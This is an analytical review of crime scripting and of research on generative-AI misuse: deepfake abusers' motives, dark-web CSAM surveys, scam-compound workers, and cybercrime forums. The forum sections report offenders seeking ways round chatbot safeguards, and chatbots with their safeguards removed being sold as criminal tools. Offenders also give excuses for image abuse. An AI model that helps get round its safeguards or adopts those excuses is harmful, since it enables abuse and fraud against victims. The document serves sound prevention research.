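The usual advice is to combine sources. In *Toward a More Structured Crime Modelling Method*, Dehghanniri and Borrion give the example of researchers who scripted online piracy from court proceedings, then used other documents to check and supplement them. This works best when the sources have different gaps. A detective's memory of a case and the court file will often have the same gaps, since both come from one investigation.

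### What would make a script good

Hervé Borrion, who supervised Dehghanniri's thesis, proposed 12 criteria for judging crime scripts in 2013: typology, traceability, transparency, consistency, context, completeness, parsimony, precision, uncertainty, usability, ambiguity and accuracy. Some of these apply to any technical document. For example, a reader should be able to trace a step back to the evidence for it, and the step should have only one possible meaning.

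Borrion's standards of completeness and parsimony are in tension. A script should include everything that significantly affects how likely the crime is and how much harm it does, but leave out anything irrelevant to the people who will use it. Judging whether a script is complete therefore requires knowing what it is for.

Dehghanniri illustrates completeness with a script in which an employee defrauds his company through fictitious invoices. All nine steps in the original are the employee's actions. Dehghanniri adds a step in which the company asks both the employee and his manager to confirm each new invoice, and argues that the fuller script reveals a better way to prevent the fraud. The measure is sensible, but the example is weak evidence for the value of completeness. The added step is the preventive measure itself, not something that happened in the crime, so he seems to have had the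 idea first and then written it into the script.

Few scripters have assessed their work against any list. Dehghanniri and Borrion divide scripting into eight stages: defining the problem, deciding what information it calls for, choosing sources, checking and improving the data, extracting what is relevant, choosing a format, organising the material and evaluating the result. None of the studies they reviewed had explicitly carried out the evaluation stage. Readers cannot easily evaluate the scripts themselves, because researchers seldom publish their raw data and usually choose a crime that nobody has scripted before.

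Readers therefore have to trust the analyst, who may have little experience. The publications in Dehghanniri's review had 341 authors, 73% of whom contributed to only one. Police forces and companies may have experienced scripters who never publish, but outsiders cannot check their scripts at all.

### Twenty-one scripts of one robbery

Dehghanniri tested whether different people would write the same script from the same evidence. He recruited 21 Dutch undergraduates who were studying safety and security but had no experience of crime scripting. They had 25 minutes of training and wrote a practice script. Then they spent 15 minutes scripting an armed robbery in a corner shop while a silent, 33-second recording of it played on a loop.

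Two researchers sorted everything the students wrote into 40 distinct steps. They agreed closely on which steps each script contained (Cohen's kappa was .88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The students agreed much less on which steps to include. The median script included eight of the 40 steps, and 19 steps each appeared in only one script.

Only five steps appeared in more than half the scripts, and most people could have listed them without watching the recording: the robber enters the shop, threatens the staff with a gun, tells them to fill a bag with cash, takes the bag and leaves.

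The students often missed details that might matter more for prevention. A customer left before the robber came in, so he may have waited for her to go, but few students mentioned her. He also threatened the staff again on his way out. Dehghanniri thinks he was trying to stop them from following him or raising the alarm, whereas the first threat was meant to get the money. Students who had already recorded one threat rarely recorded another, so the script omitted a clue about what the robber feared.

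Of the 40 steps, 16 described things that the recording did not show, such as the robber deciding that he needed money or spending it afterwards. One student reported what the robber said, although the recording had no sound. Such guesses may be correct, and they can be useful because prevention may start long before anyone enters a shop. But readers of the finished script cannot tell the guesses from the observations. Dehghanniri recommends that scripters label the guesses, which would take almost no effort.

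He also gave each script a score for completeness. A script lost points for every step it left out, and lost more for a step that many other students had included:

θ = 1 − Σwⱼ / J

Here J is the total number of steps, and wⱼ is the penalty for leaving out step j. The penalty is proportional to the number of scripts that included that step. Longer scripts scored higher, but length explained only about a third of the variation in scores (R² = .35).

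This score measures agreement with other students more than insight. A student who missed the most important detail in the recording would lose almost nothing if only one of the other 20 had noticed it, and nothing at all if nobody had. Nobody used the scripts to design a preventive measure either, so the experiment shows that they differed a great deal but not which were best.

The students were beginners writing in a second language, and experienced analysts might agree more. But the task was unusually easy, because everyone could watch the whole robbery from the same angle as often as they liked. An analyst scripting a romance scam has to piece it together from partial accounts, which leaves more room for disagreement.

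### Describing a crime and explaining it

One student wrote that the robber gripped his gun and pointed it at the staff to scare them. The grip is visible in the recording, but the reason for it is the student's interpretation. Ekblom and Gill similarly distinguish empirical scripts, which describe recurring sequences of behaviour, from explanatory scripts, which account for those sequences.

Ekblom and Gill take their idea of explanation from the biologist Niko Tinbergen, who asked four questions about any animal's behaviour: what it is for, what causes it, how it develops in the individual and how it evolved. For mugging, the questions are what the muggers want, what prompts them to act, how they learned to do it and how the method spread. Ekblom and Gill concentrate on the first two.

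An empirical script may be enough for a detective who wants to link several muggings to the same group, or for a manager deciding where to send staff. Predicting how muggers will respond to a new measure also requires an explanation of why they act as they do. Suppose the script records that they usually strike near a staircase, but not why. A barrier at the top might deter them if they choose the spot for its quick way out, but it could create a queue and make things worse if they choose it because passengers slow down there.

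Pure description is hard, though. As Dehghanniri notes, Ekblom and Gill accept that even a strictly empirical account will treat people as acting on purpose. Without assuming purpose, a scripter could not write that one man hit another "as a warning", and could only describe the movement of his arm. Scripters cannot avoid interpretation, but they can look for evidence of a motive instead of imagining what they would have wanted in the offender's place. Interviews with offenders can help, although they are subject to the problems of memory and self-flattery that the burglary researchers found.

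### How a script's purpose changes it

Dehghanniri's second experiment tested whether analysts write different scripts if they know what the scripts are for. He randomly assigned postgraduate students on crime and security courses to three groups, and 124 of them completed the task. All watched the same 78-second recording, in which three men distract a customer at a cash machine and steal his card. He told 42 students that their scripts would help to redesign cash machines and 39 that their scripts would help to improve camera surveillance. He asked the other 43 only to describe the crime.

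The researchers merged the scripts into a list of 99 distinct steps. Three experts then judged whether each step was relevant to redesigning cash machines, improving surveillance, both or neither.

| Average number of steps per script | Told about cash machines | Told about cameras | Told no purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant to cash machines | 10.4 | 8.7 | 8.7 |
| Relevant to cameras | 2.2 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
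| Relevant to neither | 8.1 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| All steps | 19.7 | 19.2 | 19.2 |

Students who knew their scripts would help redesign cash machines included nearly two more relevant steps than either of the other groups. Those who knew about the cameras included about one more relevant step than the group with no stated purpose. Both differences remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The camera group also included about one more camera-related step than the cash-machine group, but that difference was not significant after correction.

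Dehghanniri says that scripters pick out what seems relevant to their purpose and consequently ignore other details. The figures support the claim about picking out relevant details better than the claim about ignoring others. The scripts were about equally long in all three groups, and the groups did not differ significantly in the number of steps relevant to neither purpose. The students thinking about cameras recorded as many cash-machine steps as those with no purpose in mind.

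The experts' judgements of relevance are the weakest part of the experiment. The experts agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict (Fleiss's kappa was .06 for cash machines and .07 for cameras), and a majority vote settled about three quarters of the decisions. Some results are strange. The experts decided by two votes to one that the thieves' meeting after the crime was relevant to the design of cash machines. They decided by the same margin that dropping something to distract the victim was relevant to neither purpose, though the theft depended on that distraction.

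Unreliable labels would normally hide a real effect rather than create one, and the scripts shifted in the expected direction for both purposes. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that stating a purpose changes what people write. It is much weaker evidence that stating a purpose makes their scripts more useful, because that conclusion depends on the experts having correctly identified useful steps.

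Tailoring a crime script to one use can help a threat modeller, but it can also make the script less reliable for other uses. If a chatbot company commissions a script of a romance scam to improve its safeguards, the analysts will probably pay extra attention to the messages, as they should. But a bank that later uses the script should not assume that they examined the payments as carefully. Scripters could help by stating the intended use at the top.

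### Drawing scripts as formal diagrams

Some researchers hope to make scripts more consistent by standardising how they look. In Dehghanniri's review, 65% of the scripts were tables, 24% were flowcharts and 11% were text alone. *Introducing object-oriented modelling to cybercrime scripting* proposes adding two kinds of diagram to the written account, both from the Unified Modelling Language, a set of drawing conventions that software engineers use.

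An activity diagram shows actions over time. Diamonds mark decisions, and each arrow leaving a diamond is labeled with the condition for following it. Thick bars mark actions that happen in parallel. In a diagram of a romance scam, one arrow might lead from a diamond to the next message if the target has replied, and another to a new target if not. A bar could show that the scammer is courting several people at once, which is easy to miss in a numbered list of steps.

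A domain model shows the people and things involved, with their attributes and relationships, but leaves out time. In the paper's example of bank fraud, an offender targets an account, a customer owns the account, and the account contains money and can be opened with the right credentials.

The domain model addresses a problem that Cornish did not face in 1994. He could easily separate props, such as a mugger's weapon, from locations, such as a station platform. But a messaging app is both a tool and a place where people meet. Scripters now use "tool" for things as different as a web browser, a stolen password and an illegal image, so there is little to learn from comparing the tools in two scripts. A diagram that gives each kind of object its own attributes would make the comparison more meaningful.

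Shared conventions should also make it easier to see where two scripts disagree, and the paper notes that software could convert the diagrams into computer models. But even with shared conventions, the Dutch students would still have missed the customer who left the shop. Two analysts who see different things in the same robbery will draw different diagrams, and readers may trust a formal diagram more than the evidence justifies because it looks neat.

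### Whether scripting has reduced crime

Dehghanniri found no study from 1994 to 2016 that had tested whether crime scripting helps. The closest example in his review is a script of child sex trafficking within a country, which its creators used to start a structured brainstorming session on ways to intervene. Nobody evaluated the participants' ideas or compared them with the ideas of people working without a script or with a poor one, so we can't know whether the script contributed anything.

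Dehghanniri himself suggests that formal scripting may be unnecessary. Military engineers built effective defences long before criminologists named the method, presumably by asking how attackers would get in and what they would do if they met a wall, which any competent designer can ask. A detailed method also takes time to learn, and analysts may reasonably settle for a rough sketch.

Many of the measures that scripters suggest are plausible, and some may have worked, but analysts might have thought of them without a script. Comparing analysts with and without scripts would test this, and Dehghanniri's experiments already include most of what is needed: a recorded crime, a training session and random assignment to groups. Judges who did not know which analysts had written a script could then rate the proposed measures for cost and likely effect, and a police force or a company could try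 out the best ones.

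## What people who misuse generative models say about it

Researchers have far fewer offender accounts of generative AI misuse than of burglary. Wolbers, Cubitt and Cahill (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and child sexual abuse*, searched for research on that subject published between January 2010 and March 2024. They screened 985 records and found 33 studies that met their criteria. All 33 were about using AI to prevent, detect or investigate abuse, and none examined how offenders used it.

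The search covered only work in English, and the team screened only the first several hundred results in the largest databases. But a longer search would probably have found little more because, as Wolbers and her co-authors point out, reports of offenders using AI in this way had only recently begun to emerge. Researchers have since interviewed people who made sexual deepfakes of adults, surveyed people searching for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and interviewed workers from romance scam compounds.

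### Ten people who made sexual deepfakes

For *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse* (2025), Flynn, Powell and colleagues interviewed ten Australian adults who had committed sexualised deepfake abuse and 15 who had suffered it. A recruitment company invited people on its database who had agreed to hear about research. Of the 33 who said they qualified, 25 each took part in an audio call in June 2024 and received a small payment.

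The perpetrators were eight men and two women, aged 22 to 53. All ten had made images and shared them. Flynn and colleagues sorted the motives that the two groups described into four categories: causing harm, winning approval from friends, curiosity and money.

People mentioned causing harm only where a relationship had ended or someone had turned down an advance. One man made fake dating profiles of a former partner who, he said, had cheated on him, and let anyone who made contact see the altered pictures. He was very angry but took care to avoid photographs that could be traced to him. Another man, who had altered images of an employee after their relationship ended, said he had felt "out of control". His choice of audience seems more deliberate than that, because he sent the images to chat groups linked to their workplace and to one that included her adult daughter.

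Men who wanted approval from their friends often made pictures of other men. One put male friends into sexual scenes for stag parties and had some of the pictures printed on T-shirts. Another said his friends admired his skill and asked how he had made the pictures, whereas they had treated the real photographs of women he shared as trophies. A third belonged to an online group in which up to 20 people edited and passed around pictures of a member's former girlfriend. A couple of people in the group raised concerns, but the rest decided she was "fair game" because she had put the original pictures online herself.

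A test of an image generator would not reveal that argument, because it involves one user and one model, while these men had an audience that asked for pictures, praised them and occasionally objected. For these men, the friends seem to have mattered at least as much as the software, although Cornish and Clarke thought provocations mattered less than opportunities. Including the audience in a threat model also suggests other ways to intervene, such as making it easier for an uneasy group member to report what the others are sharing.

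In Monash University's *New report uncovers perpetrator and victim perspectives on sexualised deepfake abuse*, Flynn said that some young men encouraged sexualised deepfake abuse as a way to bond, but the perpetrators in her study were 37 on average. Those over 35 mentioned curiosity most often, and one said the tools were more tempting because he had not grown up with them. Curiosity was rarely a perpetrator's only motive.

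The perpetrators who described their tools needed little skill to find or use them. One ran an ordinary web search and uploaded a picture to the site he found. Another used an app made for the purpose, and a third relied on a friend who paid for several. One man said he found the ease of it "quite scary".

Flynn and colleagues conclude that easy-to-use tools have given people who might not otherwise have committed this kind of abuse the capacity and motivation to do so. Their sample supports this only weakly, because seven of the ten perpetrators had also abused people using real images, and the researchers do not report which they did first. AI may have given those seven another way to commit abuse they were already committing. That would still be uplift, but of a different kind, and without the tool they might return to using real images.

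### Who did not take part

A sample of ten is too small to show how common each motive is, and it may miss some motives. If one perpetrator in ten had a particular motive, a random sample of ten would miss it about a third of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ .35). This sample was also not random, because it contained only people who had signed up with a recruitment company and were willing to describe their abuse to a stranger while the Australian government was debating a law against sharing such images.

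The four motives do not include sexual gratification, which is surprising in a study of sexual images. The study was open to people who had made images without sharing them, but none of the ten participants had done this. People who make such images only for themselves may not think they have abused anyone, or may be less willing to talk about what they did than someone who can present it as a joke.

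None of the ten perpetrators mentioned money, but four victims described extortion by someone they had met online. In two of these cases, the victim had a video call with a stranger, who then sent fake sexual images and threatened to show them to the victim's friends. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) lists financial gain among the main motives for making sexual deepfakes. People who make them for a living are unlikely to join an Australian research panel, so a threat model based only on the perpetrators' accounts would have left out extortion.

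Perpetrators and victims agreed more closely about revenge and friends. One woman thought the classmate who targeted her wanted to make other men laugh, much as the perpetrators had said. But the men who described revenge said they were hurt or angry, while a woman whose former partner had done something similar called it a continuation of his control over her. Flynn and colleagues did not match perpetrators with their own victims, so these differences may come from different cases rather than different views of the same case. On revenge, though, the victim may know more, because she lived through what came before the images, and the perpetrator has a reason to describe them as a single outburst.

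Both groups also described little risk for perpetrators. Three victims tried to report the abuse to the police, who took no action but advised one to change her phone number and another to delete the photo. None of the perpetrators had faced legal consequences.

Impostors are harder to rule out in these interviews than in the Texas study, where visits to burgled houses exposed most of the people who lied to Cromwell and colleagues. According to *There is nothing fake about the harm*, which draws on the same 25 interviews, people qualified by filling in a short questionnaire. The lead author then checked their eligibility with them, and interviewers asked where the original pictures came from, who was in them and what software the person had used. Some of the answers are so specific and unflattering that they seem unlikely to be invented, but each person was interviewed only once, for an average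 of 48 minutes.

### The excuses

Most of the perpetrators could call deepfake abuse harmful in general and still give a reason why their own case was different. Flynn and colleagues compared these reasons with five neutralisations that the sociologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza described in 1957. An offender can deny that he was responsible, that he hurt anybody, or that the person he hurt counts as a victim. He can also criticise those who condemn him, or claim that he acted out of loyalty to something more important.

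The perpetrators often denied any injury, saying that a picture was obviously a joke or that everyone had found it funny. The man who targeted his employee called his images "art". Others denied that the target was a victim. The online group decided that the former girlfriend was an acceptable target, and one man thought his partner deserved it for cheating. Some blamed their friends or the technology, and a few thought it was oversensitive to call their behaviour abuse.

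When a perpetrator says that the software made it easy, he may be shifting the blame, as Flynn and colleagues suggest, or he may just be answering the question about which tools he used. The claim can be true even if he is using it as an excuse, and it is more credible because people with no need of an excuse agree with it. Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes CSAM, report in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) that single applications can now produce abusive images with minimal effort and no technical expertise.

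The interviews cannot show whether perpetrators had their excuses before the abuse or thought of them while answering the interviewer. In Sykes and Matza's theory, a neutralisation comes before the crime and makes it possible. A developer might be able to prevent the abuse by showing a notice that contradicts the excuse when the perpetrator uploads the photograph, but only if he already has the excuse in mind.

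Even if well timed, a single notice would not address every excuse. A statement that fake images hurt people might trouble a man who thinks he is making a joke, but it would only assure the man with the false dating profiles that his plan would work. The online group might have needed a different statement: that posting a picture does not mean agreeing to let others alter it.

Some victims played down the abuse too. One said the man responsible had made a stupid joke that went too far, and others pointed out that nobody had physically hurt them. Flynn and colleagues think this may have helped the victims cope. Playing down the abuse also helps explain why some never went to the police, so police complaints are a poor guide to how much of this abuse happens.

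### A survey on the dark web

In the largest study of offenders so far, Protect Children, a Finnish child protection charity, surveyed people who searched for terms related to CSAM on a search engine for the dark web, the part of the internet that people reach with special software to stay anonymous. The search engine withheld the illegal results and offered the survey and sources of help instead, according to Protect Children's *CSAM Perpetrator Research Report* (2026). Ofcom, the British regulator of online safety, commissioned the study because so little research covered active offenders.

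The survey ran in 24 languages between June 2025 and January 2026. The charity analysed 20,592 responses from adults who said they had searched for or viewed CSAM. The table combines the charity's figures on AI with those in Ofcom's *New research to support global efforts to tackle child sexual abuse* (2026). The last column assumes that every respondent answered every question.

| What respondents reported | Share | Number of people |
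|---|---|---|
| Had viewed AI-CSAM | 29% | 5,970 |
| Had created AI-CSAM | 10% | 2,060 |
| Had viewed or created it | 35% | 7,210 |
| Had commissioned or produced it for profit | Half of the 35% | 3,600 |

The last row is hard to believe as it stands. Half of 35% is about 17%, but only 10% of respondents said they had created any AI-CSAM, for profit or otherwise. The remaining 7% or so would have to have commissioned it without making it. Someone who commissions an image normally pays for it, so it is unclear how they would have profited.

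The other rows are also hard to reconcile. If 29% had viewed AI-CSAM, 10% had created it and 35% had done at least one of these, then 4% had done both (29 + 10 − 35). That leaves 6% who had created it without viewing it, although people generally see what they make. Perhaps this group took "viewed" to mean viewing images made by someone else.

The for-profit figure may overstate how many respondents trade for profit. The question may have combined buying, selling and swapping, since Ofcom describes respondents commissioning, exchanging and making money from AI-CSAM, or it may have been asked of only some of the people in the 35%. The two summaries give neither the wording of the question nor the number who answered it. Until those are clear, the figure is reasonable evidence that a trade in AI-CSAM exists and that a crime script should include scenes for payment and exchange, but not that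 one in six people searching for CSAM trades for profit.

Counts of images cannot settle the matter. Desmarais (2026) reports that the IWF identified more than 8,000 AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, but this count mostly reflects what people reported to it. Wolbers and colleagues cite an earlier IWF investigation that found 20,254 AI-generated images posted to one dark web forum in a single month.

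False answers could also raise the figures for rare behaviour. If 5% of respondents clicked "yes" to everything, out of boredom or to shock the researchers, they would account for half of the people who said they had created AI-CSAM, but only about a sixth of those who said they had viewed it. Soloveva, in *CSAM Perpetrator Research Report*, a presentation of the findings, explains that the sample included only people who said they had answered honestly. This excludes false answers only from people who admitted to giving them. Respondents were not paid, so they had no financial reason to pose as offenders.

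A survey of American teenagers raises the same doubt. In *Prevalence of generative artificial intelligence sexualized image usage by adolescents* (Steel, 2026), 55% of 557 respondents aged 13 to 17 said they had made at least one image with software that digitally undresses people. In an earlier American survey that Wolbers and colleagues cite, only 11% of those aged 9 to 17 knew of peers who had used AI to make sexual images of other minors. Steel's respondents were older on average, his question also covered consensual images, and the technology had spread between the two surveys. Those differences may explain the gap, but some teenagers may also have claimed to have done what they had only heard about.

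Self-selection is another problem. In a separate study, described below, the same search engine blocked about 22,000 searches for CSAM a day. If that rate held throughout the survey, the charity received roughly one usable response for every 245 blocked searches. Many people search repeatedly, so this is not a response rate, but respondents could still differ considerably from other searchers. People who already feel uneasy about their searches may be more willing to answer questions about them. The most experienced offenders may not appear at all, since someone who already knows where to find CSAM does not need a search engine.

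Dark web surveys reach people whom prison interviews miss. *Using survey data from offenders on the Dark Web* (2026) compares 3,782 people who were searching for CSAM or seeking help, including a group who reported no criminal charges. Such surveys can also question people during an attempt to offend, a situation burglary researchers could only simulate.

As with the burglars, respondents' descriptions of their methods are easier to trust than the totals. Those who had created AI-CSAM said they had taught themselves by trial and error, used several different tools and met few restrictions. This matches what the IWF's analysts have seen. Respondents may have viewed more AI-CSAM than they reported, because three in five could not tell AI-generated images from others.

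Some respondents also warned that AI-CSAM could lead people to seek images of real children or to act on their fantasies. Soloveva presents this as a risk of escalation, and it may well be one, but offenders are a much better source on what they have done than on what other people will do. Researchers would need to follow people over time to find out whether they escalate.

### What people do when they see a warning

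About a third of respondents (34%) remembered seeing a warning while searching for CSAM, and 19% said that a platform had banned or otherwise punished them. Protect Children emphasises the many people who said that a warning had made them reflect or change their behaviour. Ofcom reports that too, but adds that many respondents ignored the warnings or did not care about them.

*Preventive Pathways* (2026), by the charity Protect Children, reports that the same search engine blocked more than 3 million searches over 140 days in 2025, each time showing a warning with a link to anonymous help. People clicked the link after 12% of the warnings. The researchers also tested different wordings, and every version drew a higher click rate than a neutral message. *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking*, by Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues, describes this experiment in full. After the researchers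 redesigned the warnings and began to rotate them, the average click rate rose from about 9% to about 16%.

The experiment is much better evidence than people's memories that wording matters, but it is weaker evidence that warnings stop people. The search engine had already withheld the results, so the link to help was one of the few things left to click on. Someone could also follow it and then search elsewhere. In a survey that accompanied the experiment, three quarters of those who had seen a warning said they had reflected on their behaviour or changed it. Reflecting takes no effort, so separate figures for the two answers would be more useful.

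The finding still matters to AI companies, which usually test whether a model refuses a request, not what the person does next. Nominet's *More than 70 million attempts to access child sexual abuse imagery intercepted* reports that the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a British charity, already runs warnings in some AI chatbot services. A company could vary the wording of a refusal, as the search engine did, and compare how many users rephrase the request, leave, or ask for help after each version.

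Respondents also said that they avoided platforms with age checks or strict sign-up rules and preferred those where they could stay anonymous. A developer that tightens its sign-up rules may deter such people, but they may move to an image generator with weaker safeguards.

### Workers in scam compounds

Interviews with fraudsters about AI are rarer than reports about AI fraud. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) reports the most extensive interviews, held between 2022 and 2025 with 145 people from inside South-East Asian scam operations. These operations run a version of the romance scam in which the scammer, posing as a lover, eventually persuades the victim to put money into a fake investment. Of the 145 insiders, 115 were low-level workers, most of them trafficking survivors, whom the researchers found through charities, survivor networks and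 other contacts. The other 30 included team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists.

The workers said managers had already broken the job into small, standard steps. They copied and pasted from prepared dialogues, collected a fixed list of facts about each new contact, and passed victims to senior staff once they had won their trust. One survivor had posed as a successful woman in the beauty industry. Her bosses had picked that trade because most men would not ask much about it and it suggested she did not need their money.

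Gressel and colleagues estimate that 87% of the labour is conversation that a language model could take over. The figure comes from one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, so other compounds may differ. They also ran a capability test in which 22 people chatted for a week with a human and a model, believing both to be human. Participants complied with 46% of the model's requests and 18% of the human's. The test shows that a model can do the work. Managers might want to use one because, according to the interviews, they have to house, guard and feed the people who do the work now.

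The interviews also show a limit of the idea that offenders weigh effort, risk and reward. A worker who faces violence for missing a quota chooses neither the crime nor the software. Her account is good evidence of what happens in a conversation, but she may know little about strategy. One man's only source for the claim that the fake investment sites were cheap to buy was his team leader. To find out whether a compound will replace its workers with models, researchers need to ask the people who would decide, and the sample included far fewer of them than workers.

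AI seems to have been routine in the scam compounds by the end of the study. Frank on Fraud's *Every Scammer in the Compound Now Uses ChatGPT* (2025), an industry blog post about the research, reports that every scammer interviewed from late 2024 onwards used AI in their daily work. The University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals* reports that researchers have seen little real benefit from AI on cybercrime forums. But compound workers spend all day writing to strangers, often in a language they barely know, and language models are best at this kind of work.

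Scammers who work for themselves choose their own tools. In Friday Digital's *Young men who set up international romance scams*, a 20-year-old in Lagos describes sending AI-generated videos of a woman to the foreigners he courts. This is one man's account to a magazine, and he may have been showing off, but the videos would address doubts about whether the woman exists, which written messages cannot do.

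### How good a fake has to be

Developers and researchers often judge an image generator by how realistic its pictures are. Some of these offenders needed realism. The extortionist needs a picture that the victim's friends might believe, and the man with the false dating profiles needed one that would pass for his former partner. Realism mattered less to others. One of Flynn's perpetrators thought a picture was harmless when it was clearly a joke, so a cruder fake might have suited him better. A safeguard that blocks only convincing images of real people would do little to stop him, and the friend in the picture might still feel humiliated.

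Two of the motives, impressing friends and curiosity, will probably also fade once everyone can make such images in seconds. Friends admired the skill in a picture because they did not know how to make one, and the older perpetrators were curious because the tools were new to them, but a man's wish to hurt a former partner does not depend on the technology being new.

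## What crime forums and providers' records show

People who answer a researcher's questions know they are being studied, whereas offenders on a crime forum are talking to one another, and those who type a request into a chatbot usually just want it to do something. Researchers who read cybercrime forums have mostly found curiosity and disappointment about AI, but AI companies, which can read the requests, describe offenders who benefit a great deal from it.

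### Cybercrime forums

Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026), in *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, studied conversations on 21 forums between January and July 2025. They used an AI search tool from a company that monitors such forums and employs one of the researchers. The tool returned 12,707 threads about malicious uses of AI. After reviewing a summary of each, the researchers kept 163 threads, which contained 2,264 messages from 1,661 people. They sorted this material by hand, using categories based partly on the stages of adopting any new technology: hearing about it, forming an opinion, trying it, putting it to use, and keeping or dropping it.

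Members most often discussed how to use ordinary commercial AI products for crime, including how to get round their safeguards and obtain cheap or stolen subscriptions. ChatGPT came up in 32 of the 61 conversations about legal products. Some members preferred models they could run on their own computers, which had fewer restrictions and which no company monitored. Others replied that these models were too slow and too weak for serious work. In early 2025, criminals who wanted the privacy of a local model therefore had to accept a weaker one.

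Members also discussed 27 products sold specifically for crime, but 21 came up only once or twice. Experienced members suspected that many were ordinary chatbots with the safeguards bypassed, sold under sinister names. In their larger study of cybercrime forums, Hughes and colleagues quote the apparent developers of one such product admitting that anyone could get the same results from ChatGPT.

Dupont and colleagues say that 17.6% of the 163 conversations raised concerns about AI, but their percentages all fit a total of 250 coded items instead. If the percentages are shares of those items, 44 items were expressions of concern, and they could have come from as many as 27% of the conversations. Half of the 44 were doubts that AI was much use, mainly because it made mistakes in code and could not handle complex tasks. Others were complaints that AI was filling the forums with worthless posts,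 or fears that using it would expose people to the police.

Some of the doubters had a financial motive. One member argued that good malware needs original thinking, which a model trained on old code cannot supply, and then added, "I am probably trying to protect my job out here". Skilled programmers have a reason to talk AI down and people selling AI products have a reason to talk it up, so a count of opinions on a forum partly reflects members' financial interests.

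The fear of exposure is more useful to someone designing safeguards. Members widely believed that the big AI companies watched their users and cooperated with the police, and they warned one another to keep names and other identifying details out of their requests. Some also suspected that criminal AI products would take anything their users had stolen. In rational choice terms, monitoring had raised the perceived risk even for people it had never caught. Dupont and colleagues suggest that police could add to this distrust by flooding the market with fake products and planting stories about AI getting criminals caught. That might work, but it would also make the forums a worse source for learning what criminals really do.

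The study concludes that criminals' use of AI was still at the stage of "experimental curiosity" in the first half of 2025, with only a small core of innovators. The small number of conversations is weak evidence for this, because the researchers excluded discussions of sexual images, automated cryptocurrency trading and long lists of free AI tools. They considered sexual images peripheral to their question, although making them may be one of the easiest ways to misuse AI.

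Hughes and colleagues show how much the choice of sample matters. They collected 97,895 threads started between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and December 2025, and read 3,203 of them closely. They drew some of these at random and had a language model pick out others about AI-assisted coding. The threads the model picked were longer, more detailed and more obviously relevant, but on their own they would have been "wholly misleading", because other uses of AI were far more common. Dupont and colleagues also began with an AI search, so their sample may be similarly biased towards people with a lot to say about AI.

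The two studies still came to much the same conclusion. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone using a language model to discover a new vulnerability (a weakness that lets an attacker in), and no market in AI services for running a cybercrime business. They argue that forum members with a working method would have shown it off, because that would have earned them money and admiration. But a method can be worth more if rivals don't know about it, and they accept that the most effective users may keep quiet. The argument is stronger for beginners, who have to ask for help somewhere, than for professionals.

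Forum members' complaints also give some evidence that safeguards slowed them down. From late 2024, they said that ways around the safeguards were harder to find and usually stopped working within a week. Hughes and colleagues suggest also measuring the effect of safeguards by the price of services that misuse AI for customers. In 2023, one seller charged a dollar for a fake nude picture of any woman the buyer chose. If safeguards improve, such services should become more expensive, and if a popular product starts making the pictures for free, the sellers should lose their customers. Prices also fall as the technology gets cheaper, so a researcher would have to compare them with the price of similar but lawful images.

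*AI in the underground*, an analysis by the security company Sophos, covers forum posts from the first months of 2026. It gives examples rather than counts, and Sophos did not test the products that members advertised. Since January, its researchers had seen more offers to hire or work with people who could use AI on someone else's behalf. These offers are better evidence of adoption than speculation about the future, since the people advertising were at least prepared to pay. Yet Sophos found only a limited number of criminals had built generative AI into their tools for deceiving people, and members were still arguing about whether it would put them out of work.

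One of its examples shows how bravado can mislead a reader. A forum administrator described a new program for hiding malware and said he had used AI to improve it. His post was almost identical to one someone else had published on a social network the day before. Someone reading only the forum would have recorded an innovation by a trusted member, when he may have just copied an announcement.

### Forums about child sexual abuse

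Offenders were more enthusiastic on forums where people exchange child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Davy (2024), in *AI-produced child sexual abuse material*, describes how researchers at Anglia Ruskin University searched dark web forums for posts from 2023 mentioning AI. The search returned 19,951 results, including 9,238 posts, and the researchers read a sample. Members admired those who made AI-CSAM and called them "artists". The makers were not computer experts, but learned from guides circulated on the forums and asked more experienced members for help. They then encouraged others to start.

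The people in Protect Children's survey who had made AI-CSAM also said they had taught themselves. Davy's account suggests that self-teaching can include a lot of help from others. A crime script limited to one man and his software would leave out the scenes in which he asks for advice, shows others what he has made and recruits new makers. It would also miss some of the harm to real children, because forum members asked one another for existing abuse material to practise on, which spreads those images further.

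Davy also found that some members had started making more extreme material, perhaps because they had become desensitised. Forum posts are better evidence of this than survey respondents' warnings, because a researcher can follow what the same person posts over several months. But the software also improved during 2023, so some members may have made more extreme images only because it had become able to produce them.

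These forums probably took to AI sooner than the cybercrime forums did because the model's output is itself what people seeking abusive images want, and they can have it made to order. A novice hacker wants access to a computer or someone's money, and can already get ready-made programs for that.

More recent counts suggest that offenders keep adopting new versions of the technology. According to the Internet Watch Foundation's *'Dangerous' AI child sexual abuse reaches record high*, the charity's total for AI-generated child sexual abuse material was 14% higher in 2025 than the year before. The total included 3,443 videos, a more than 260-fold increase. If both comparisons are with 2024, the number of still images fell by about a third, so offenders seem to have been switching to video as well as making more material overall. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI CSAM Report 2026* (2026) says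 that AI-generated material was still a relatively small proportion of all reports. Since the counts depend largely on what people report, they show the kind of material in circulation more reliably than the amount.

### Crime before and after ChatGPT

Both kinds of forum study record what people said about AI. Another approach is to ignore what they said and look for a change in crime itself. Luu and Samuel (2025), in *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime*, used two public databases, one with about 464 million reports of internet addresses involved in malicious activity and the other with 281,115 reports of cryptocurrency scams. For each, they compared roughly a year before the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 with a year after it, using a method called interrupted time series analysis:

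Yₜ = β₀ + β₁Tₜ + β₂Dₜ + β₃Pₜ + εₜ

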